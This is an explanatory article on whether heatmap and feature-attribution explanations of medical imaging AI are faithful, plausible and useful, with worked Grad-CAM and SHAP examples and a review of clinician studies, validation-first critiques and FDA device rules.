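# Evaluating whether explanations of medical AI are trustworthy enough for clinical use

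## What a heatmap is and what it can be right or wrong about

Medical AI systems that read images return a label, such as "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax", or a number, such as a score of 0.82 for malignancy. The computation behind this output uses millions of learned parameters and nobody can follow it by reading it, so developers often attach an explanation. In radiology this is usually a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the output. An attribution method determines the colours by giving each part of the input a score for its contribution. Research on such methods is called explainable AI. A heatmap may make a clinician trust a system more without describing the system accurately or improving the clinician's decisions.

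A breathless patient has a frontal chest X-ray. A model gives the image a score of 0.91 for pneumothorax, and the viewing software lays an orange patch over the top of one lung. Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The radiologist might conclude from the patch that air has collected there, that the model computed its score mainly from the pixels there, or only that another specialist would have pointed to the same place. The software is designed to show just the second of these, which pixels mattered most to the score, and it does so only approximately.

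### The score under the patch

The model in this example is a classifier. It takes in pixel values and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each condition it covers, and a threshold turns each number into a label. A score of 0.91 for pneumothorax means a 91% chance of pneumothorax only if the model is calibrated. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) define a model as calibrated if, among all the cases that receive a probability p, a fraction p have the disease.

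Current models often give unreliable probabilities. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) examined six models that link X-rays to the text of radiology reports, and found all six miscalibrated and overconfident. In three of them, the pneumothorax probabilities clustered around 0.5. Two of these, MedCLIP and CheXzero, still ranked films fairly well, with AUCs for pneumothorax of 0.88 and 0.80 on a large public collection. (AUC is the chance that a random film with the disease scores higher than a random film without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.) For such a model, a score of 0.53 might be alarming and 0.47 reassuring. A heatmap explains the model's score, whether or not that score is an accurate probability of disease.

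### Explaining a model after the fact

Some models need no separate explanation. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) gives the example of a regression with two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The coefficients w₁ and w₂ show how the model works in general, and the products w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ show how it arrived at one patient's result. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) makes the more general point that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler model that approximates it.

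A heatmap is normally a post-hoc explanation. Developers train a classifier without designing it to be interpretable, then apply a separate procedure to explain it. Because the heatmap is an approximation, it can misdescribe the classifier, a risk that reading a regression's own coefficients avoids. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, observe that post-hoc methods dominate in radiology because many AI tools now deployed there are complex black boxes. They add that researchers increasingly dispute the old assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate.

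### Grad-CAM, step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced gradient-weighted class activation mapping, the procedure behind a large share of medical heatmaps. It applies to convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer slides small filters across its input to produce feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly a learned pattern occurs at each place. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer because the patterns there are complex enough to relate to a diagnosis, and later layers do not preserve position.

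1. For every cell of every feature map, compute the gradient of the pneumothorax score, meaning how much the score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients over each map. The average, αₖ, becomes the weight of map k.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
4. Set negative values to zero, enlarge the grid to the size of the image, and colour it.

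The map before enlargement is L = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …), where Aₖ is the k-th feature map. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because they want only the features that raise the chosen class's score. They reason that negative cells probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well when negative values were kept.

Suppose a network has two feature maps, each a two-by-two grid. Map A responds to a thin line like the edge of a collapsed lung, and map B responds to ribs. Map A's gradients average (2 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, and map B's average −0.5.

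| Cell | Map A | Gradient, A | Map B | Gradient, B | 0.5 × A − 0.5 × B | Negatives dropped | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Upper right | 1 | 0 | 3 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lower right | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The patch comes out strongest in the upper left, with a weaker glow in the lower right.

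Real grids are larger, but still coarser than the smooth picture on the screen suggests. In VGG, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells. For an input of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, or a 2.5 cm square on a film 35 cm wide. Enlarging the grid interpolates the colours between cells and adds no information. The soft border of the orange patch therefore does not trace anything in the chest, and a thin rim of air can fit inside a single cell. Shrinking the X-ray before classification also removes detail. Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, shrank their X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels and acknowledge that this may have made subtle pneumothoraces impossible to detect.

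It is also easy to read too much into colour intensity. Standard practice is to rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, so full red marks the strongest cell in that film. Films that score 0.2 and 0.95 can therefore have equally red patches.

The lower-right cell of the table shows a less obvious problem. Its gradient in map A is zero, so a line at that spot has no effect on the score. The heatmap still highlights it, because the averaging in step 2 spread the upper-left cell's gradient over the whole map. If a network computes its score as one weighted sum over all these cells, a cell's contribution is its value times its own gradient, added up over the maps, so the lower-right cell contributes nothing. Draelos and Carin identified this flaw and proposed HiResCAM, which skips the averaging and multiplies each cell's value by its own gradient. They prove that for networks ending in a single such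 weighted sum, HiResCAM highlights only locations that raised the score, and that Grad-CAM does not guarantee this.

The flaw does not occur in networks that first average each feature map to one number and then take a weighted sum of those numbers. Every cell in a map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing and the two methods give identical heatmaps. DenseNet-121, a common choice for chest X-rays, has this form. Grad-CAM can therefore be sound in one product and misleading in another, so a purchaser has to ask which network each product uses.

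### SHAP, with fever and cough

Much patient data comes as rows and columns: age, temperature, laboratory values. For these the usual attribution method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee built on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players here are the patient's features and the payoff is the gap between the model's average output and its output for this patient. The share of feature i is

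φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, M is the number of features, and f(S) is the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in S. In words: reveal the features one at a time, note how much the expected output moves when feature i appears, and average over all possible orders.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) work through a small example in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. A decision tree gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. If patients are divided equally among the four combinations of symptoms, the average score is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, revealing the fever first raises the expected score from 20 to 40, because half of feverish patients also cough. Revealing the cough then raises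 it from 40 to 80. Fever is therefore credited with 20 points and cough with 40. In the opposite order, these credits are swapped. Averaged over the two orders, each symptom gets 30 points, and together they account for the 60-point difference between the average score and this patient's score.

If the model is changed so that a cough adds 10 points whether or not there is fever, the average score rises to 25 and this patient's score to 90. Fever gets 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, an average of 30. Cough gets 25 or 45, an average of 35. The feature with the larger effect gets the larger share, as it should. An older method for decision trees, which follows only the order in which the tree splits on the features, gives fever 40 and cough 25, which ranks them in the wrong order.

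Lundberg and Lee prove that among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature never loses credit when a change in the model gives it more influence. The proof is sound, but they assume that one can compute the expected output when some features are unknown. Software often approximates this by treating features as independent, which fever and cough are not. The 30 points for fever also describe only the model's arithmetic, so they are no reason to think that lowering a patient's temperature would reduce the patient's risk.

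### Older methods still in daily use

Two other methods are also common. Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) moves in small steps from a blank reference image to the real one and accumulates each pixel's gradient along the way, so that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) blanks out random segments of an image, records how the model's score changes, and fits a simple linear model to those changes.

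All four methods are about a decade old, and they are still the ones a hospital is most likely to encounter. Durak and colleagues describe saliency maps as the most widely used explanation method in radiology, and Grad-CAM as one of the most common ways to make them. Of the 305 studies with post-hoc explanations counted in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a scoping review, 163 used visual maps such as Grad-CAM, 111 used feature scores such as SHAP and LIME, seven used written explanations, and six used similar cases. For three-dimensional scans, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* found Grad-CAM or a closely related method in 21 of 32 studies, Integrated Gradients or plain saliency maps in four, and SHAP in two.

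These figures describe research papers, and products on sale may differ. The figures also don't show which methods are better. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular health professionals, attributes the repeated choice of the same few methods to popularity rather than systematic comparison. Many researchers provide no explanation with their models. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found explanations in only 40 of 213 studies.

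### Four questions about one patch

We can ask four questions about the film with the orange patch. The first is whether the prediction is correct, which we can settle by examining the patient, for instance with a CT scan. The second is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used. We have to check this against the model, not against the patient or the radiologist's opinion. The third is whether the explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces a human expert. The fourth is whether it is useful, meaning that the person who sees it makes better decisions than they would without it.

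Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to establish, because nobody has a complete, readable account of the model to compare the heatmap with. Selvaraju and colleagues instead masked patches of an image one at a time, measured how far the model's score moved, and checked whether Grad-CAM had given high values to the patches that mattered. Over 2,510 everyday photographs, the rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The three established methods they compared scored between 0.168 and 0.220. Grad-CAM was thus more faithful than those methods, but it still agreed only loosely with the masking test. Later researchers have found that some popular methods fail much cruder checks.

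The chest drain shows how the four questions can have different answers. A drain is a tube that lets the air out, so on an X-ray it marks a pneumothorax that someone has already found and treated. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) took a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and had a radiologist go through its errors. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one, which are the untreated patients whose lives are at risk. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, which is why the overall figure looked good. The drain had become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease.

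Newer designs still have this weakness, to varying degrees. Sourget and colleagues found that five of their six models did better on pneumothorax with drains than without. The sixth ranked pneumothorax films no better than chance on their main dataset, so it hardly counts as an exception. Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on top of one of these models and saw a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. That figure is uncertain, because they found drains in three of five inspected films whose labels recorded none. Developers can also design systems to reduce the problem. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) built a system that first isolates the lungs and then classifies small patches within them. They report comparable performance with and without tubes.

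Suppose the patient has a drain and the orange patch sits on it. The prediction is correct and the heatmap may well be faithful, but no radiologist would find the drain a plausible reason for diagnosing pneumothorax. Wollek and colleagues saw patches of this kind from both Grad-CAM and a newer attention-based method. An implausible map can still be very useful, particularly to a developer. In a non-medical example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses and saw from the heatmaps that it relied on faces and hairstyles. They added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, which raised accuracy on a more balanced test set from 82% to 90%.

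If the model still relies on the drain but the patch falls over the top of the lung, where the air is, the prediction is as correct as before and the heatmap looks plausible, but it is false as an account of the model. Durak and colleagues consider this the more worrying failure, since nobody can distinguish such a map from a faithful one by looking at it. In an extreme version of this, Wollek and colleagues showed three radiologists a mix of real heatmaps and artificial ones, which the researchers had drawn from expert outlines of the pneumothorax and which therefore carried no information about the model's workings. On correctly detected cases, the radiologists rated the artificial maps useful in 19 of 30 readings (63%), against 46 of 90 (51%) for Grad-CAM. The numbers are too small to rank the two, but they suggest that a radiologist's approval of a heatmap has little to do with its faithfulness.

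A heatmap can be faithful and plausible even when the model's prediction is wrong. On a chest X-ray, a skin fold can produce a line that closely resembles the edge of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). If the model gives a high pneumothorax score because of that line and the heatmap highlights it, the heatmap correctly shows what the model relied on, and the highlighted area is exactly where a radiologist would expect to find a pneumothorax. A radiologist who checks the line may recognise the fold and overrule the model, but another may take the highlighted location as confirmation of the prediction.

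A heatmap can be faithful and plausible, and the prediction correct, without being useful. If the pneumothorax is large and the radiologist saw it at once, the heatmap changes nothing. Conversely, a highlighted patch that misrepresents the model might still draw the radiologist's eye to a thin rim of air they had overlooked. Rating usefulness is therefore a poor substitute for measuring it. The three radiologists in the same study judged 39% of the Grad-CAM maps useful, yet seeing those maps improved neither their sensitivity (the share of pneumothoraces they caught) nor their specificity (the share of healthy films they cleared). They rated the attention-based maps useful 47% of the time and caught 86 pneumothoraces in 135 readings with them, compared with 83 without them, a difference that could easily be chance with only three readers.

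## Stating what the explanation is for

A heatmap may be useful to one person and useless to another. The radiologist with the breathless patient has a minute or two to decide whether to believe a score of 0.91. Months earlier, the committee that bought the software wanted to know whether the model had learned to recognise chest drains. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), which covers workshops and a pilot study, reports a similar split among participants. Clinicians valued explanations of single cases, while regulators showed little interest in how the model had reached a particular decision and mainly wanted to be sure that clinicians could use the explanations safely.

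Anyone who evaluates an explanation should therefore begin by writing down who will use it and for what. Software engineers have a template for this, a 2019 definition quoted in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025). It says that a system must be explainable to a target group, in a context, with respect to some aspect of the thing that needs explaining. The pneumothorax model, for example, might have to be explainable to the duty radiologist, during reporting, with respect to which pixels raised the score. That is more precise than "transparent", but almost any heatmap would qualify. The template omits what the radiologist will do better with the heatmap, and only a claim about that can be tested and shown to be false.

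| Purpose | User | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one prediction | Clinician responsible for the patient | With the heatmap, clinicians overrule more of the model's wrong outputs than with the score alone, and accept at least as many of its right ones | Reader study with enough cases on which the model is wrong |
| Find a lesion faster | Radiologist | With the heatmap, radiologists find small lesions sooner and miss no more abnormalities elsewhere on the film | Timed reader study on films with expert-marked lesions, some of them outside the highlighted area |
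| Audit the model before purchase | Hospital committee, developer or regulator | Reviewers who see heatmaps detect a shortcut more often than reviewers who see only performance figures | Blind trial with several models, some of which the organisers have trained to rely on a shortcut |
| Inform a patient | Patient, with the treating clinician | Patients who receive the explanation can say more accurately how certain the diagnosis is and why the doctor preferred it to the alternatives | Randomised comparison of consultations with and without the explanation, followed by questions to the patient |
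| Account for a decision later | Investigator of a possible error | With the stored explanation, investigators identify the cause of a wrong output more often than with the stored image and score alone | Exercise on cases with faults that the organisers planted |

Each claim compares the explanation with the same system without it, because the score alone may already do most of the work.

Whether an explanation passes evaluation can depend on how the claim is worded. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 films and wrong on 20. When radiologists see only the model's scores, they accept 72 of the right outputs and overrule 8 of the wrong ones, which makes 80 correct readings. With heatmaps, they accept 76 of the right outputs and overrule 5 of the wrong ones, which makes 81. A committee that had written down "improves accuracy" would approve the heatmaps, but the claim in the first row has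 failed because the radiologists now catch fewer of the model's mistakes. If the model then moves to a hospital where it is right on only 60 films in 100, and the radiologists accept and overrule its outputs at the same rates, they will read 70 films correctly with the scores alone and 67 with the heatmaps.

### What clinicians say they need

A heatmap provides only part of what clinicians say they want from an explanation. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The researchers asked them to imagine an unexpected alarm for imminent cardiac arrest, or an unexpectedly high urgency score for a patient who looked well. The clinicians saw an explanation chiefly as a way to justify what they did next, for instance to colleagues and patients.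 Ten people, most of whom already knew something about the technology, cannot represent the profession, but later interviews in other countries have found many of the same wishes.

Clinicians want to know where a model fails. The clinicians in Toronto would accept limited accuracy if they understood the reason, such as the model not using part of a patient's history. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. Most interviewees wanted clinicians to be able to compare a patient with those in the training data. One clinician asked whether a model trained only on N1 cancers, a category of spread to the lymph nodes, would suit an N2 patient.

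Mingels and colleagues also cite a misuse of the kind these clinicians fear. Developers had built a tool to predict recurrence in patients who had completed curative treatment for breast cancer, but others used it to choose the first treatment, and it gave inadequate recommendations. An attribution method would not have exposed the mistake, because the tool was computing what its developers intended.

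Clinicians also ask how sure the model is. In Toronto, they regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation and suggested showing results only when the model is very certain, because staff already get too many alarms. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), six of 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses asked for information about certainty and possible bias. Overall performance figures don't show how certain the model is about a particular result. One Dutch clinician remarked that a model with an AUC of 0.88 may still have the wrong balance between sensitivity and specificity for the question at hand. Heatmaps don't show certainty either, because the software usually rescales the colours for every film.

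The wish for explanations that fit clinical reasoning calls for more caution, because agreement with a clinician's thinking makes an explanation plausible but does not show that it is faithful to the model. Twelve of the 14 Australians linked their trust to such agreement, and clinicians in the 2025 workshops and pilot study also trusted the model more when the explanation matched what they knew.

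Rahman and colleagues showed participants correct alerts about deteriorating patients, with the top three factors according to each of two explanation methods. In one case, the first method put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top, while the second did not list it. The participants were largely untroubled, because the alert was right and they would assess the patient themselves anyway. Six indicated that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But the researchers had deliberately chosen cases with correct predictions, so the study cannot show whether anyone would have used an explanation to recognise a false alarm.

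Finally, clinicians want something they can act on. Tonekaboni and colleagues observe that highlighting a patient's age is pointless if the staff would do the same at any age. Ten of the Australians asked for usable information such as trends in vital signs, and one nurse saw little value in length of stay as a factor because everybody knows that long stays bring complications. Time also limits what clinicians can use, and the 2025 workshop participants found explanation graphics potentially confusing and slow to read, especially when they had to work out how several features combined. The Toronto clinicians thought that seeing similar past patients could help with a difficult diagnosis, but not in intensive or emergency care.

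Another weakness of interviews is that people often cannot say what they need. Sporsem and colleagues spent 18 months with a Norwegian team whose model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers first asked clinicians which explanations they would need, but got no usable answer. Then, for one infant at a time, they waited until the clinicians had decided on further treatment, showed them the risk score without an explanation, and waited for questions. The model gave the second infant a 1% risk, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one of them asked to see what the model had seen. The developers responded with a graph of the model's risk estimate for every five seconds of video, so that clinicians could rewatch the seconds with the highest estimates and judge for themselves.

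The eighth infant was the best test of the graph, because the model put the risk at 76% and the clinicians thought it was low. The clinicians watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, with poor results. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to keep a closer watch. The developers took this as evidence that the clinicians had come to trust the graph. The graph did prompt a second look, but the episode doesn't show whether that was warranted, because specialists can usually diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence only between the ages of one and two. The study is also very small, with nine infants and three clinicians. Still, the graph has an advantage over most heatmaps because it shows the model's own outputs rather than a second procedure's approximation of the model.

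### The case for validation instead

Some critics think that asking for explanations is a mistake. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection against bias that supporters promise, at least for decisions about individual patients. They want developers to validate models rigorously instead, and they see explanations as tools for auditing. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, take up Ghassemi and colleagues' objection that a heatmap's colours show which region mattered but not which feature of it, so the radiologist has to supply the reason.

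In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that post-hoc explanations give users only "ersatz understanding". On their account, a post-hoc method fits a simple, readable function to the outputs of the black box. The fit cannot be perfect, or the function would be no different from the black box. The reasons it gives therefore may not be the actual reasons for the output, and users falsely believe they understand the model better. Babic and colleagues add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, which a doctor would rightly find suspicious.

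This describes LIME well but fits Grad-CAM less well. Grad-CAM trains no second model, and on some networks its account of the last layer is sound, though it does not cover the earlier layers. Besides, an approximation can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) argues that an explanation need not be exhaustive, only sufficient for doctors and patients to understand the clinical implications, and that the minimum standard depends on the clinical situation and its risks.

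*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) compares AI with the rest of medicine. To justify a recommendation fully, an expert would have to base it on causal knowledge of the disease and principles for applying that knowledge, which doctors often cannot do. They use treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands, such as lithium for bipolar disorder, because trials have shown that the treatments work. London therefore argues that evidence of a system's accuracy can matter more than an account of how it reaches its results. Babic and colleagues add that a doctor prescribing a drug may know little about the trials behind it and reasonably relies on its approval and on other experts' scrutiny. They want regulators to ask for well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier AI devices, that show how the system performs when its intended users operate it.

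Trial results are averages, however, and a clinician treats one patient at a time. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that a model can perform acceptably on average and still make serious errors about individuals. Suppose a model is right about 950 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of its 50 errors fall among the 100 patients who have had lung surgery. It is then 95% accurate overall, but about 98% accurate for patients without surgery and only 70% accurate for patients with it. From the overall accuracy alone, a clinician can't tell that a patient belongs to the group for which the model is less accurate.

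If the developers know that surgery matters, they can report the 70% separately, and the clinician needs a warning rather than a heatmap. Drugs carry such warnings even when their mechanism is unknown, so this part of the objection doesn't undermine the comparison with drugs. If nobody has noticed the pattern, an odd-looking heatmap might be the first sign that this patient is an exception, but the heatmap might equally look normal. The objection identifies a real gap in validation but doesn't show that explanations fill it.

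Other defences of explanation have the same limit. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann and colleagues examine explainability from the perspective of several disciplines and assess it against four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. These principles are good reasons to want an accurate explanation, but they cannot be used to check whether a given heatmap is accurate. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that explanation is critical in poorer countries, where clinicians often lack the tests and specialists needed to check an AI output. The need is greater there, but so is the danger, because a clinician without a CT scanner has no easy way to find out that a convincing explanation supports a wrong answer. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted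 trust that such explanations can create.

Another response is to build readable models, so that there is no black box to explain. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares this strategy with post-hoc explanation and with reliabilism, the view that proven reliability is enough to justify relying on a system. He finds readable models the most promising, both for ensuring that a model works in new settings and for joint decisions by clinicians and machines. Babic and colleagues also favor readable models for some decisions. If a model's estimate of kidney damage determines who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would accept lower accuracy in return for rules that everyone can inspect beforehand. For image recognition, they worry that requiring simpler models would reduce accuracy too much.

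Readable models may also make errors harder to notice. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk from 2020, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when the model was a black box.

### Which purposes hold up

The critique hardly applies to using heatmaps to find lesions faster. A radiologist who uses the highlighted patch to decide where to look, and then examines the film, needs the patch to be in the right place but does not need to know how the model computed its score. Sporsem and colleagues cite earlier fieldwork in which radiologists similarly used regions that an AI system had marked on CT scans to form their own judgement of its predictions. The purchaser should still ask whether a model trained specifically to outline lesions would work better.

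Using a map to check a single prediction is much harder to defend. The radiologist has to judge from the map whether to believe the score, so the map must be faithful, and maps of right and wrong predictions must differ in ways a radiologist can see. A skin fold can resemble the edge of a collapsed lung, so even a faithful map of a wrong prediction can look like the map of a right one. A committee should treat the map's usefulness for this purpose as a hypothesis until a reader study supports it. Clinicians' answers suggest that a calibrated probability, or a warning that the patient differs from the training population, might serve the purpose instead. Babic and colleagues propose letting users vary the inputs and watch the output change, which, like the Norwegian graph, shows them the model's actual outputs.

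Patients mostly want to know things that a heatmap does not show. Ploug and Holm list questions a patient might reasonably ask: why the doctor thinks they have this disease, which alternatives the doctor considered, how good the AI is, and why the doctor did or did not follow its advice. A doctor who has weighed several diagnoses against the symptoms can explain why one fits better than another. Attribution methods do not normally make that comparison. SHAP, for example, compares a patient's score with the average score, not with the score for a rival diagnosis. Ploug and Holm's main objection stands, although they go too far when they describe most current explanations as general accounts of a system, since SHAP and Grad-CAM both explain single outputs.

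Explanations in terms that patients recognise may work better. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* cites studies of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in which showing a patient's individual risk factors helped clinicians explain the result to the patient. A hospital would have to test whether patients then understand their diagnosis better.

A heatmap is a poor basis for accounting for a decision later, whatever records the law may require. Babic and colleagues warn that a post-hoc rationale can obscure the source of a mistake, particularly when a system chains several black boxes together and the investigator has to combine a partial explanation of each. A hospital does better to keep the image, the score and the exact version of the software. Ploug and Holm note that a model that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, so the hospital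 can rerun the case and then change it, for instance by masking the chest drain. The hospital should also keep any heatmap the clinician saw, because it may have influenced the clinician even if it misrepresents the model.

The critics endorse using explanations for auditing. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend it, and Babic and colleagues accept that researchers can use imperfect explanations to form hypotheses and improve a system. An auditor looks at hundreds of heatmaps and can tolerate errors in some of them. If the heatmaps repeatedly highlight chest drains, the auditor can test whether the model relies on them without using heatmaps, by comparing its performance on X-rays with and without drains.

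Such an audit can give a hospital grounds to reject a model, but not to accept one whose maps look normal, because the model may rely on a shortcut the maps don't show. Catching bias also takes knowledge of the biases in the clinical data as well as of how the models work, as Ghassemi stresses in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of her talk. The radiologist does not need to see the heatmaps, so a hospital can use them in its audit and leave them off the clinical screen.

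## Finding out what regulators require

A hospital that audits a model with heatmaps will rarely break a rule by not showing them to clinicians. None of the American, European and British rules described here requires a heatmap, though several affect what a manufacturer must prove if it chooses to show one.

The word "transparency" covers two duties that people often confuse. A manufacturer must give its customers information about the device as a whole: its intended use, the data behind it, its measured performance and its known limits. This information is the same for every patient, so it can go in a leaflet. The manufacturer may also have to explain individual outputs, such as why one patient's film scored 0.91, and only the software can do that. Most binding duties concern information about the device, which a heatmap does not provide.

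### The American exemption for advice a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless a statute exempts it. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software. The agency explains how it interprets this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance document whose recommendations are not binding. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy transcript.

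Software must meet four conditions to be exempt from regulation. It must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal such as an ECG. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision and not replace their judgement. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

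That last condition, which looks like a legal demand for explanations, has no bearing on heatmaps, because software that analyses an X-ray has already failed the condition about images. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap could not exempt it. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a recommended diagnosis, if the software meets the other conditions. But if the same software also analyses the image to produce the findings, it is a device that the agency will oversee.

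A risk calculator that uses age, blood pressure and laboratory values can qualify. The FDA recommends that its developer describe in plain language the intended patients, the required inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. Almost all of this describes the calculator as a whole. The FDA also recommends showing relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected inputs, and says clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the logic applied to that patient. This is the closest it comes to asking for an explanation of a single output.

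A SHAP chart that attributes 30 points to fever would supply a little of this, but it would omit the training population and the validation results, and it might not show that a blood test was missing. The FDA does not require such a chart, since a developer could instead show which criteria in a practice guideline the patient meets. Mondaq's law-firm analysis *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes the agency's test as whether the professional can understand the basis of the recommendation, whatever technique produced it.

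The exemption also excludes software for urgent decisions, because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours is a device even if it uses only routine data. The deterioration alerts that Rahman and colleagues showed to intensive-care staff would probably be devices in the United States for the same reason. The agency links urgency to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It counts both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared as automation bias.

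Commentators disagree about how much the 2026 revision changed. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) says the FDA is backing away from using automation bias and urgency as factors. The agency removed them from its discussion of what counts as supporting a professional, but the current text still applies both factors to independent review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) therefore concludes that the approach to urgent decisions has not changed. It adds that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

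### The product's category decides whether a patch may appear

Software that reads images has to follow rules that depend on its category. The table summarises four categories from the eCFR, the official online edition of US federal regulations.

| Category | What the product may show | Evidence the manufacturer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification (§ 892.2080) | An alert that a film needs early review, with no location marked | Effective triage, such as a shorter time to review, and the software's performance on its own |
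| Detection (§ 892.2070) | Marks on parts of the image that may be abnormal, without a recommended diagnosis | Better performance by readers who use the device |
| Diagnosis of lesions suspicious for cancer (§ 892.2060) | Information that characterises a lesion | Better performance by readers, and the software's performance on its own |
| Detection and diagnosis (§ 892.2090) | The presence, location and characteristics of a finding | Better performance by the intended users, the software's performance on its own, and localisation accuracy if it shows a location |

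By definition, a triage product does not "mark, highlight, or direct users' attention" to any part of the film. If the manufacturer sells its pneumothorax software for triage, the software cannot show the orange patch on the film. A hospital that asks such a vendor to add heatmaps is asking for a different kind of device, supported by different evidence.

In a detection-and-diagnosis product, the patch would most likely count as a localisation output, and the manufacturer would have to test its accuracy. That test compares the patch with the location of the disease, not with the part of the image the model used. A patch over the air at the top of the lung could therefore pass even if the model had based its score on the chest drain, while a patch that faithfully showed the model's reliance on the drain would fail.

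The evidence about readers leaves another gap, because the manufacturer has to show that the device helps, but not that the heatmap does. Suppose radiologists catch 70 of 100 pneumothoraces unaided, 80 with the score alone, and 78 with the score and the heatmap. A manufacturer that compares only the complete product with unaided reading can report that radiologists caught eight more pneumothoraces with the device, even though they would have caught two more without the heatmap.

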